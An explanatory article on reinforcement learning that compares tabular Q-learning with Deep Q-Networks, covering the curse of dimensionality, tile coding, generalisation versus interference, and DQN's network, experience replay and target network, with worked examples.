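# Deep Q-Networks compared with tabular Q-learning: generalisation, stability, and the cost in computation and memory

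## Why does a table of values stop working as a problem grows?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its basic methods. In its original, tabular form, the program keeps a table with one number for every pair of situation and action, and corrects these numbers as it gains experience. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) follows the same learning rule but computes the numbers with a neural network instead of looking them up. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and used it to learn seven video games from the screen image and the score.

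A table is easy to program, each update takes a handful of arithmetic operations, and there is a proof that its numbers settle at the correct values. But each additional quantity that describes the situation multiplies the number of entries, and the agent has to fill in every entry separately.

### States, actions and values

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it acts on. In the standard account (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*), the two interact in steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which is the information it bases its decision on, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a robot arm that moves objects from one place to another, the state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, the actions might be motor voltages, and the reward might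 be +1 for each object put in its place. The theory assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property).

Most methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts as 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

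The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well from then on. Correct action values, for which the usual symbol is Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward that follows, s′ the next state and a′ any action available there. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that has Q* needs no model of its environment and no planning. It takes the action with the largest entry for its current state.

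In principle, one could solve these equations directly, with one equation for each state-action pair. That requires the probability of every outcome of every action, which is rarely known. It also requires a great deal of computing. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their time.

### The Q-learning update

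Q-learning estimates the same values from experience. The table starts with arbitrary numbers. After each step the agent has a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and it changes the entry for the pair it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The temporal-difference error is the whole bracket, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The step size α sets what fraction of the gap the update closes.

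Suppose the entry for "right" in the current state is 2.0. The agent moves right, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose two entries are 5.0 and 3.0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5 and the error is 5.5 − 2.0 = 3.5. The new entry is 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. No other entry in the table changes.

The 5.0 in this calculation is itself an estimate, and early in training it may be badly wrong. Learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting to see how things turn out, but it also passes errors from one entry to another until the later entries improve.

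An agent that always takes the action with the largest entry might never discover a better one. A common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the largest entry but picks at random in a small fraction ε of cases. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives an example in which ε is 0.1, so the agent explores on one step in ten.

The update uses the largest entry for the next state, whatever the agent does there. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns the values of always taking the best action from data that a different way of acting produced. Sutton and Barto illustrate the consequence with a grid on which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning found the correct values for the edge route, but its random moves sometimes sent the agent over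 the cliff. Sarsa, a related method whose target uses the action the agent takes next, settled on a longer, safer path and collected more reward during training.

### What the table guarantees, and what it leaves out

Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table's values converge to Q* with probability 1. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and with bounded rewards. It requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each state-action pair must be below 1, and they must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both sum conditions. A constant step size fails the second, although practitioners often use one.

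Watkins and Dayan use an imaginary card game to prove that Q-learning converges. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one experience, and the cards form a pile with the newest on top. To take an action, a player searches down the pile for the first card that matches the current state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards beneath it. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. They show that the entries in the Q-table are exactly the optimal values of this game, and that the game resembles the real problem more and more closely as the pile grows.

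A table's main limitation is that a state-action pair the agent has never tried keeps the initial value the programmer gave it, however much the agent has learned about nearly identical states. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem for Q-learning therefore requires endless visits to every pair. They point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker requirement when outcomes are random. They also limit the theorem to look-up tables, because Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

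Even a small table can fill slowly. Sutton and Barto ran tabular Q-learning in a maze with 47 states and four actions, 188 entries in all, with a reward only at the goal. The first run took about 1,700 steps and taught the agent only the last move before the goal. Each later run added about one more step to the known route, and the agent needed about 25 runs to reach near-optimal performance. A version that also replayed 50 remembered transitions after each real step needed three runs. Much of the delay therefore came from the one-step update rather than the table itself. However, replay only reuses state-action pairs that the agent has already tried, so it cannot fill in the entries for untried pairs.

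### How fast the table grows

If a state consists of N variables and each can take m values, there are m^N states, and the table needs m^N entries for each action. With four variables of ten values each and two actions, the table needs 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 entries, or 80 kilobytes at four bytes each. With eight such variables and four actions, it needs 10⁸ × 4 = 400 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. According to *Backward Approximate Dynamic Programming*, a textbook chapter on related methods, listing all states tends to become impractical at three or four dimensions.

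The last column below gives the time an agent would need to try every pair 100 times if it made 50 decisions a second and spread its visits evenly.

| Variables | Values per variable | Actions | Entries | Memory | Time for 100 visits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 20,000 | 80 KB | 11 hours |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 million | 16 MB | 93 days |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 400 million | 1.6 GB | 25 years |
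| 8 | 20 | 4 | 102 billion | 410 GB | about 6,500 years |

An ordinary laptop can hold the 1.6-gigabyte table, but a robot would need 25 years of practice to fill it, which is too long to be practical. For a physical machine, the time needed to gather experience becomes a limit well before storage does. A fast simulator makes it possible to fill a larger table, but it does not change how quickly the table grows with the size of the problem.

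In theory, too, tabular Q-learning needs more samples as the table grows. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) analyses its *sample complexity*, the number of samples needed to bring the largest error in the table below a chosen level. The analysis assumes generous conditions, in which a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state–action pair in every round. The total is the number of pairs times the number of rounds, so going from 20,000 entries to 400 million multiplies it by at least 20,000, even if the number of rounds stays the same. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best bound for Q-learning is also worse than the one achievable by first estimating a model of the environment, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

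Learning slows further because real agents visit some state-action pairs more often than others. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvari, 1997) derives an upper bound on the long-run error that depends on R, the probability of sampling the least-sampled pair divided by that of the most-sampled one. When R(1 − γ) is below one half, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(R(1−γ)), where t is the number of samples. With γ = 0.9 and equal sampling, a hundred times more experience lowers the bound by 37 per cent. If the least-sampled pair comes up a tenth as often as the most-sampled one, it lowers the bound by less than 5 per cent. Learning can be much faster in practice than this bound implies.

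Video games have far more possible states than any of these problems. The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, which is 1,024 bits, so the memory alone can be in 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 10³⁰⁸. Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has nearly 68,000 digits.

Nearly all of these states may never occur, so an agent can save memory by storing entries only for those it meets. It can also play well without good values everywhere. Sutton and Barto note that TD-Gammon, an exceptionally skilled backgammon program, may well misjudge positions that never arise in games between experts. But in large problems almost every state the agent meets is new, and a table that grows on demand has only its initial guess for a new state. A screen that differs from a familiar one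 by a single pixel is a different state with its own empty entries. Mnih and colleagues call the approach "totally impractical" because it estimates each value separately, "without any generalisation".

### Dividing up a continuous variable

Angles, speeds and battery charge are continuous, so a designer who uses a table has to divide each variable into bins and treat all values within a bin as the same. Narrower bins distinguish more states but make the table larger.

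Wide bins merge states that need different actions. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that records its charge only as high or low. When the charge is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. If "low" covers everything below half, a robot at 45 per cent should perhaps keep searching while a robot at 5 per cent should go home, but the table has one set of entries for both. Wide bins also violate the Markov property. The chance that a search will drain the battery depends on the exact charge, so it depends on how long the robot has been working as well as on the label "low".

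Narrow bins avoid this but enlarge the table. Doubling the number of bins for each of eight variables multiplies the entries by 2⁸ = 256, as shown in the last row of the table above. Each new bin then receives on average 1/256 as many visits, and nothing learned in one bin carries over to its neighbour, even if the right action is the same in both. Bins of unequal width can help. For a pole balancing on a cart, a designer might use narrow bins near the upright position, where a small lean to either side calls for opposite pushes, and wide ones elsewhere. But choosing the widths well requires knowing in advance where the best action changes, which is a good part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

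### Networks, weights and gradient steps

The alternative is to compute action values from a formula that all states share, and in a DQN that formula is a neural network. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training changes the weights using the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. A gradient step then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a network with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and no nonlinear function gives an estimate of 1.0. If the target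 is 2.0, the error is 1.0, and the gradient equals the input, 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 × 2 = 0.7, and the estimate rises to 1.4. The step deliberately closes only part of the gap. A network normally has far fewer weights than there are states, so fully correcting the estimate for one state would disturb the estimates for many others.

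## How does a function in place of the table let an agent generalise?

When all states share the same weights, an agent can have a reasonable estimate for a state it has never visited, but it can also make a correct estimate worse. Both effects follow from the update rule, which differs from the tabular rule by a single factor.

### From table entries to weights

Let w be the list of weights and Q(s, a; w) the value that the formula gives for action a in state s. The target and the temporal-difference error, δ, are the same as before, with this formula in place of the table. The aim is to make ½δ² smaller. If the target were a fixed number, the gradient of ½δ² would be −δ∇Q(s, a; w), where ∇Q is the gradient of the estimate. A small step in the opposite direction gives the update:

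w ← w + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w) ] ∇Q(s, a; w)

The target contains an estimate that depends on the same weights. The update ignores that dependence and follows only part of the gradient, so researchers call it a semi-gradient method. The omitted part would change the next state's estimate without good reason. In the earlier example, the agent raised an entry from 2.0 to 2.35 because the best entry for the next state was 5.0. The full gradient would also lower the 5.0 by 0.1 × 0.9 × 3.5, or about 0.32, to bring the two closer, even though the agent has learned nothing bad about the next state. Sutton and Barto note that semi-gradient methods typically learn much faster, but the convergence guarantees for true gradient methods do not cover them.

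The simplest formula, used in linear approximation, estimates the value of a state-action pair as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers a designer chooses to describe the pair. The gradient of the estimate with respect to the weights is the list of features.

A table is a special case of this weighted sum, in which every state-action pair has its own feature that is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others (a "one-hot" list). The sum then equals that pair's weight. The gradient contains a single 1, so the update adds αδ to that weight and leaves the others unchanged, exactly as in tabular Q-learning. A table cannot generalise because no two pairs share a nonzero feature.

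### Tile coding

Dividing a variable into bins gives each bin one feature, so what the agent learns in one bin does not carry over to the others. Tile coding, which James Albus introduced in 1971, lays several grids, called tilings, over the same states, each offset by a fraction of a tile. Every state lies in one tile of each tiling, and its value is the sum of the weights of those tiles. Nearby states share most of their tiles, and states further apart share fewer.

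For example, eight tilings can cover the range of angles at which a pole leans. Each tile is 8° wide, and each tiling starts 1° further along than the one before. Suppose the pole is at 10.5° and the temporal-difference error for the chosen action is 1. The program divides the overall step size of 0.5 by the number of tilings, so each of the eight active weights rises by 0.0625 and the estimate rises by 0.5. At 12.5° the pole lies in six of the same eight tiles, so the action's estimate there rises by 6 × 0.0625 = 0.375.

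| Angle of the pole | Tiles shared with 10.5° | Rise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5° | 8 | 0.5 |
| 12.5° | 6 | 0.375 |
| 14.5° | 4 | 0.25 |
| 18.5° and above | 0 | 0 |

An agent with wide tiles can still learn fine distinctions. Angles 1° apart differ in one tile, so they can have different values once the agent has enough experience. Sutton and Barto showed this by training linear functions on a square wave, which jumps between a low and a high value, using the same number of features in narrow, medium and broad versions. Early in training, broad features spread the effect of each example widely, and narrow ones produced a bumpy curve. After 10,240 examples, the three curves were nearly the same.

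With two or more variables, tile coding also needs less memory than a single fine grid. Sutton and Barto applied it to a car too weak to climb a hill without first backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. They used eight tilings, with each tile covering an eighth of the range of positions and an eighth of the range of speeds. That makes roughly 8 × 64 = 512 weights for each action, yet gives a resolution of 1/64 of the range in both position and speed. A single grid with that resolution needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. The 512 weights cannot reproduce every pattern that 4,096 separate entries could, but they don't need to if the values change fairly smoothly.

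The designer controls how learning spreads by choosing the shape of the tiles. Long tiles spread it further along one variable than another. Stripes that ignore one variable spread it across that variable's whole range, but an agent with only stripes cannot learn that a particular combination of values of two variables is special. Learning this requires tiles that depend on both variables, and each added variable multiplies the number of such tiles.

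*Toward Real-Time Decentralized Reinforcement Learning using Finite Support Basis Functions* (Lobos-Tsunekawa, Leottau and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2017) describes an example of this growth, in which a simulated humanoid robot was trained to kick a ball while walking. The researchers placed 15 bell-shaped features along the distance to the ball, and 11 and 13 along two angles, which gives 15 × 11 × 13 = 2,145 combinations before counting which foot is forward. A bell curve is never exactly zero, so the program has to add up a term for every combination each time it makes an estimate. The researchers replaced the curves with functions that are zero outside a narrow range, so only a few terms need adding. Their complete design cut execution time by up to 99.94 per cent, although part of the saving came from splitting the control among three separate learners. Narrow functions reduce the computation,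 but the number of weights still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Hashing can reduce the number of weights by assigning many tiles at random to a smaller set of weights. It often works well because an agent needs high resolution in only a small part of the state space, but it also makes some unrelated states share weights.

### Generalisation and interference

The tile-coding example follows a rule that holds for any formula with a gradient. An update at the pair (s, a) changes the weights by αδ∇Q(s, a; w). For a small step, the change in any other estimate is approximately the change in each weight times the sensitivity of that estimate to the weight, added up over all weights:

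change in Q(s̃, ã; w) ≈ αδ [ ∇Q(s̃, ã; w) · ∇Q(s, a; w) ]

Here (s̃, ã) is the other state-action pair, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With a table, the inner product is 1 for a pair with itself and 0 for two different pairs. With tile coding, it is the number of tiles the two pairs share.

In the one-weight network from the end of the previous section, an update with an input of 2, an error of 1 and a step size of 0.1 raised the estimate by 0.4. The same update raises the estimate for a state with input 3 by 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, which is more than it raises the estimate it was meant to correct. It lowers the estimate for a state with input −1 by 0.2.

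For linear functions the rule is exact, and because the features are fixed, the inner product of two states' features stays the same throughout training. For a neural network the rule is an approximation that gets worse as steps get larger. The gradients also depend on the current weights, so two states that strongly affect each other early in training may barely do so later.

The rule does not account for whether two states should have similar values, so it can produce either useful generalisation or harmful interference. If the estimate for the pole at 12.5° should also be higher, the rise of 0.375 saves the agent some practice. If that estimate was already right, it is now 0.375 too high, and the agent has to visit that state again to correct it. In the cliff grid described earlier, moving down from the squares along the edge gives a reward of −100, but moving down from the row above gives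 a reward of −1. If the two rows share features, every fall also lowers the estimate for the harmless move.

Further training does not always remove such errors. Sutton and Barto describe a chain of four states with true values 4, 3, 2 and 1, in which the first two states share one weight and the last two share another. The estimates settle at 3.5 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second, so all four remain wrong by 0.5. If the agent visits one state of a pair more often, the shared estimate moves towards that state's true value. An agent with function approximation is therefore usually most accurate in the states it visits most. A table avoids this trade-off if the agent visits every entry often enough.

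### What a neural network adds

With linear approximation, the designer has to know beforehand which states should share features. A weighted sum also cannot express how two features interact. If a pole is leaning to the right, a high speed to the right means it is about to fall, while a high speed to the left means it is righting itself. Weights on separate "angle" and "speed" features cannot represent this. The designer has to add features for the combinations, or use a function that can learn them during training.

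A small network can represent the interaction with two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output). Let θ be the pole's angle and v its velocity, in suitable units and both positive to the right. One hidden unit computes max(0, θ + v) and the other max(0, −θ − v). A unit in the next layer adds the two outputs, which gives the absolute value of θ + v. The result is 3 for a pole at angle 2 moving right at speed 1, and also for a pole at angle −2 moving left at speed 1. It is only 1 for a pole at angle 2 moving left at speed 1. If the network multiplies this result by a weight of −1 to estimate the value of leaving the pole alone, the two falling poles correctly get the lowest estimate.

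The estimates for a pole falling left and a pole falling right use the same weight. When the agent lets the pole fall to the right and adjusts that weight, the estimate for falling left changes by the same amount. These two states are far apart in angle and velocity, and they would share no tiles in the tile coding described above.

The programmer does not have to specify these hidden units, because training starts from random weights and adjusts them by backpropagation. For an active unit of the kind above whose output goes straight to the estimate, each incoming weight changes by the product of the step size, the temporal-difference error, the unit's outgoing weight and the corresponding input. The features therefore change to bring the estimate closer to its target, which depends on the rewards. As a result, two states that look different can come to share features because they lead to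 similar rewards, and states that look almost the same, such as a ball just within reach of a paddle and a ball just out of reach, can come to have different features.

A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as required. Each unit needs a nonlinear function, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Suitable weights therefore exist, but gradient steps may fail to find them. When a linear function learns from known correct values, it has one best solution, or one set of equally good ones, and small enough steps lead to it. A neural network can instead settle on weights that no small change would improve, even though other weights would give a much lower error.

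### Why convolution suits images

In an ordinary network layer, each unit has a separate weight for every pixel, so learning to detect a ball in the top left corner doesn't help a unit detect one in the bottom right. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at many positions across the image, so what the filter learns at one position also applies at the others. In terms of the inner-product rule, images with the same object in different places have similar gradients for the filter's weights.

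Sharing weights also greatly reduces the number of weights in the layer. The first layer of Mnih and colleagues' Atari network has 16 filters, each covering 8 × 8 pixels in four successive images, which gives 16 × 256 = 4,096 weights. The filters move four pixels at a time, so each produces 20 × 20 outputs and the whole layer produces 6,400. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and number of outputs would need about 181 million weights. The network's last layers combine the outputs from all positions, so it can still use an object's position.

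This built-in assumption about images may explain much of DQN's success. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with linear functions, which learn no features. Earlier linear methods for Atari games had divided the screen into blocks and recorded which colours appeared in each. Liang and colleagues added features for pairs of colours at a given distance from each other, such as a yellow pixel three blocks below a red one, wherever the pair appeared on the screen. An agent using the resulting set of almost 6.9 million features scored higher than agents using any of the four earlier feature sets in 41 of 53 games. In Pong, where the earlier methods had rarely scored more than a few points, the new agent won by 20 to 15 on average.

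With further features for movement and better object detection, the linear agent became competitive with DQN. So on many of these games, an agent can do well with fixed features as long as they ignore absolute position. But Liang and colleagues designed their features for Atari screens after DQN had shown what worked, and a different kind of input would need a new design. Convolution also depends on the input, since it makes sense for pixels, where neighbours are usually related, but not for a list of joint angles in arbitrary order.

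### Neural networks before DQN

Neural networks had learned values from experience long before DQN. The best-known example is TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). It estimated the expected outcome from each position instead of the value of each action. Because it had the rules, it could choose a move by scoring every position it could legally reach. After each move, it adjusted the network's weights to bring its estimate for the previous position closer to its estimate for the new one.

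In its first experiments, TD-Gammon received only the number of pieces on each point of the board. The best network had 198 inputs, 40 hidden units and about 8,000 weights. It trained for 200,000 games according to Tesauro, or 300,000 according to Sutton and Barto. At 50 to 60 moves a game, 200,000 games contain some ten million positions, roughly one in every ten trillion of the 10²⁰ that exist. Even so, the network played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-designed features. Some patterns in the network's hidden weights resembled features an expert might have designed.

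Hand-designed features were still useful alongside learned ones, however. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the input, the program became much stronger. A later version, which also had more training and looked a short way ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

Similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers had less success. Mnih and colleagues recount that many researchers came to see backgammon as a special case, perhaps because the dice make a program explore and values change smoothly from one position to the next. Others showed that Q-learning with a nonlinear function can diverge, and most research turned to linear functions. Plaat recalls that until 2013, people who worked on games widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

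Some researchers continued to combine Q-learning with networks. In work published in 1993, Long-Ji Lin trained small networks with experience replay, which reuses stored transitions and sped up learning in the maze described earlier. Lin's agents received a short description of the state rather than an image.

*Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) took the reuse of experience further. Its method, NFQ, stores all the transitions the agent has collected. In each iteration it computes a target for every stored transition and then trains the network on the whole set. Because the set still includes old transitions, learning from new ones interferes less with what the network learned before. Riedmiller found that NFQ needed relatively few interactions to learn good control on three benchmark problems. In *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (2007), Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp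 used NFQ to steer a real car, training the network on data collected on the car itself, without a simulator.

Each iteration of NFQ requires computation proportional to the amount of stored data. If the agent retrains after every 1,000 new transitions, with one pass over the data each time, it will have processed about 500 million transitions by the time it has collected a million. Retraining on all the data is practical for a robot with a few thousand transitions, but not for a game that supplies millions. DQN instead trains on a small random sample at each update, so the computation per update stays the same however much data the agent has stored.

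NFQ was also applied to images before DQN was introduced. Riedmiller's project page, *data efficient rl*, describes a 2010 system by Lange and Riedmiller that learned to control a toy race car from raw pixels. Systems of this kind first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and gave those numbers to NFQ as the state. An autoencoder learns to reproduce the image without regard to rewards, so it may preserve a large background and lose a ball that covers only a few pixels. Mnih and colleagues trained all the layers together on the temporal-difference error, so the network could learn features that distinguish good actions from bad ones.

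## How does a Deep Q-Network learn, step by step?

In 2015 the group behind the 2013 Atari network, working at the company DeepMind, published a revised version in the journal *Nature*. This is the algorithm that people usually mean by DQN. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that it used one network design and one set of settings for 49 games, and received only the screen, the list of available actions and the score. During training, the program repeats the following loop:

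1. Turn the latest screens into a stack of four small grey images.
2. Choose an action, at random with probability ε and otherwise the one with the largest estimated value.
3. Store the resulting transition in a replay buffer.
4. After every fourth action, draw 32 stored transitions at random.
5. Compute a target for each of them with the target network, an older copy of the weights.
6. Take one gradient step that moves the current estimates towards the targets.
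7. After every 10,000 actions, copy the current weights into the target network.

### From the screen to the input

An Atari 2600 produces 60 images (frames) a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. The program converts them to grey and shrinks them to 84 by 84, which leaves about a fifth of the pixels. It also chooses an action only once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. Mnih and colleagues explain that this lets the program play roughly four times as many games in the same time, because running the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action.

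Skipping frames can hide objects that blink. Using only every fourth frame made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so the 2013 version used every third frame for that game. The usual remedy now is to combine the last two frames by taking the larger value of each pixel (Castro, 2025, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*).

The network needs several images because a single one shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The four images are four frames apart and together cover 14 frames, just under a quarter of a second. Anything that happened earlier and left no trace on the screen is missing from the state, so the Markov property holds only approximately. Castro found that changing the number of skipped or stacked images had a large effect on DQN's scores.

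Frame skipping also makes the units confusing. The 2015 paper gives the length of training as 50 million frames, but these are agent steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) describes the same set-up as 50 million steps, or 200 million emulator frames. At 60 frames a second, that is a little over 38 days of continuous play. The discount rate of 0.99 also applies per agent step, so a reward 100 steps (about 6.7 seconds) away counts for 37 per cent of its value.

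### The network

The stack of images passes through three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Every layer except the last replaces negative sums with zero.

| Layer | Filters or units | Filter size | Filter moves by | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 |
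| Fully connected | 512 | – | – | 512 |
| Output | one per action | – | – | up to 18 |

An output of the first layer depends on an area of 8 by 8 pixels, an output of the second on 20 by 20, and an output of the third on 36 by 36. The 512 units then combine information from the whole screen. The last layer is linear because an action value can be any number, including a negative one.

In some earlier systems, including NFQ, the network takes a state and an action as input and outputs one value, so finding the best of 18 actions takes 18 passes through the network. A DQN takes only the state as input and has a separate output for each action, so one pass gives all the values. This also saves computation during training, because each gradient step needs the best next action for 32 transitions. With 18 actions, that takes 32 passes instead of 576.

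Researchers still use this design. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) uses a DQN with the same numbers of filters and units, and it also takes a gradient step on 32 transitions after every four agent steps. But its buffer is a tenth of the original size, and it copies the weights every 1,000 steps.

### Choosing actions and storing transitions

At first the agent acts entirely at random. Over the first million steps, ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.1, and then stays there. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, reproduced the algorithm and listed details that the 2015 paper barely covers. For example, the agent takes 50,000 random steps before the first gradient step, so that the network does not overfit to a handful of early experiences. The agent also does nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at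 the start of each game, which varies the starting position because the emulator is deterministic.

After each action, the program stores a transition in a buffer: the state, action, reward, next state, and a flag for whether the game ended. The buffer holds the latest million transitions, about 18.5 hours of play. Once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest.

If the flag shows that the game has ended, the target is just the reward, because no further reward can follow. During training, DQN also sets the flag when the player loses a life, which teaches the agent that a lost life ends all future reward. Roderick and colleagues found that in Breakout, an agent with this extra flag learned much faster at first, but an agent without it reached similar though more variable scores about halfway through training. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the agent with the extra flag did significantly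 better throughout. Setting the flag on a lost life relies on prior knowledge about games, and a robot may have no equivalent signal. It also complicates comparisons between published scores because, as Castro notes, two widely used software libraries do it by default and two others do not.

### One gradient step

Let w be the current weights and w⁻ the older weights in the target network. Training aims to reduce the loss:

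L(w) = average of ½ [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w) ]²

The average is over transitions drawn at random from the buffer, and each gradient step estimates it from 32 of them. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, δ, with the next state's value now estimated using w⁻. Between copies, w⁻ does not change, so the target does not depend on w, and −δ∇Q(s, a; w) is the full gradient of ½δ². The network therefore learns from fixed targets for 10,000 agent steps at a time, which ordinary neural network training handles well.

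Suppose one of the 32 transitions has a reward of 1, the target network's highest value for the next state is 5.0, and the current network's estimate for the action taken is 4.2. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95, and the error is 5.95 − 4.2 = 1.75. Before computing the gradient, the program limits each error to between −1 and 1, so this transition changes the weights as if the error were 1. The limit doesn't change the target, and later updates can bring the estimate closer to 5.95.

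Error clipping prevents a few surprising transitions from changing the weights drastically. It is equivalent to using a loss that is quadratic for errors up to 1 in size and linear for larger ones. When outcomes are random, clipping can bias the estimate. If the target is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the rest of the time, the correct estimate is the average, 1. With clipping, the rare large error counts as only 1, so the upward and downward updates cancel out on average at an estimate of about 0.11.

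The algorithm computes an error only for the output of the action taken, because the transition doesn't record what the other actions would have led to. The update can still change the other actions' values, because all the outputs depend on the same earlier layers.

The program adjusts the network's weights using RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. Roderick and colleagues found that DeepMind's code used an unusual version, which measures how much the gradients vary around their running average. With the standard version, they had to reduce the basic step size from 0.00025 to 0.00005. Their average scores on Pong, Breakout and Seaquest were then 19.7, 339 and 6,309, compared with 18.9, 401 and 5,286 in the original. A programmer who uses the published settings with a standard library may therefore get a different algorithm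 from the one in the paper.

### Why the agent learns from a buffer

Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for storing transitions instead of taking a gradient step on each one as it arrives and then discarding it.

Experience replay lets the agent learn from each transition more than once. The agent draws 32 transitions for every four it adds to memory, so it uses each one about eight times on average. This reuse helps because experience is slow to collect and the agent learns little from a single small gradient step.

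Random draws also break up the correlation between successive transitions. Thirty-two consecutive steps cover about two seconds of a game, and the screen hardly changes in that time. The steps therefore carry mostly the same information, and a gradient computed from them would adjust the shared weights to suit that one situation. Thirty-two random draws from 18.5 hours of play are much more varied.

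Finally, the buffer mixes transitions from many past versions of the agent's behaviour, so with a million transitions stored, the training data change slowly. Without the buffer, the current weights determine what the agent learns from next. If moving left has the highest value, most new transitions come from the left side of the screen. If a small change in the weights then makes moving right look better, the data shift to the right side. Mnih and colleagues warn that this feedback can trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge.

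Most of the stored transitions come from actions chosen with older weights or at random, so replay only works with an off-policy method such as Q-learning. Sarsa's update would use the next action recorded in an old transition, which the current agent might not choose.

The buffer draws a rare, informative transition no more often than a routine one, and it discards both after a million steps. Roderick and colleagues point out that four new transitions arrive between gradient steps, so the buffer's contents reflect the agent's current behaviour more closely than they would with a gradient step after every action.

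### Why the targets come from an older copy

The DeepMind group added the target network because an update that raises Q(s, a) often also raises the values of the next state, which raises the update's own target. Successive Atari states look nearly the same, so by the inner-product rule a change to one state's estimate largely carries over to the next state's.

In the example above, the estimate was 4.2, the best next value was 5.0 and the error was 1.75. Suppose a gradient step raises the estimate by 0.1 and the best next value by 0.09. If the target came from the same weights, it would rise almost as much as the estimate, from 5.95 to about 6.04, and the error would fall only to 1.74. With the older copy of the weights, the target stays at 5.95 and the error falls to 1.65.

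The copy delays this feedback but does not remove it, because the higher estimates enter the targets at the next copy. With a gradient step after every fourth action, the network has 2,500 gradient steps to fit one set of targets before they change. (The text of the 2015 paper counts the interval of 10,000 in updates, which would make it four times as long, while the pseudocode counts steps.)

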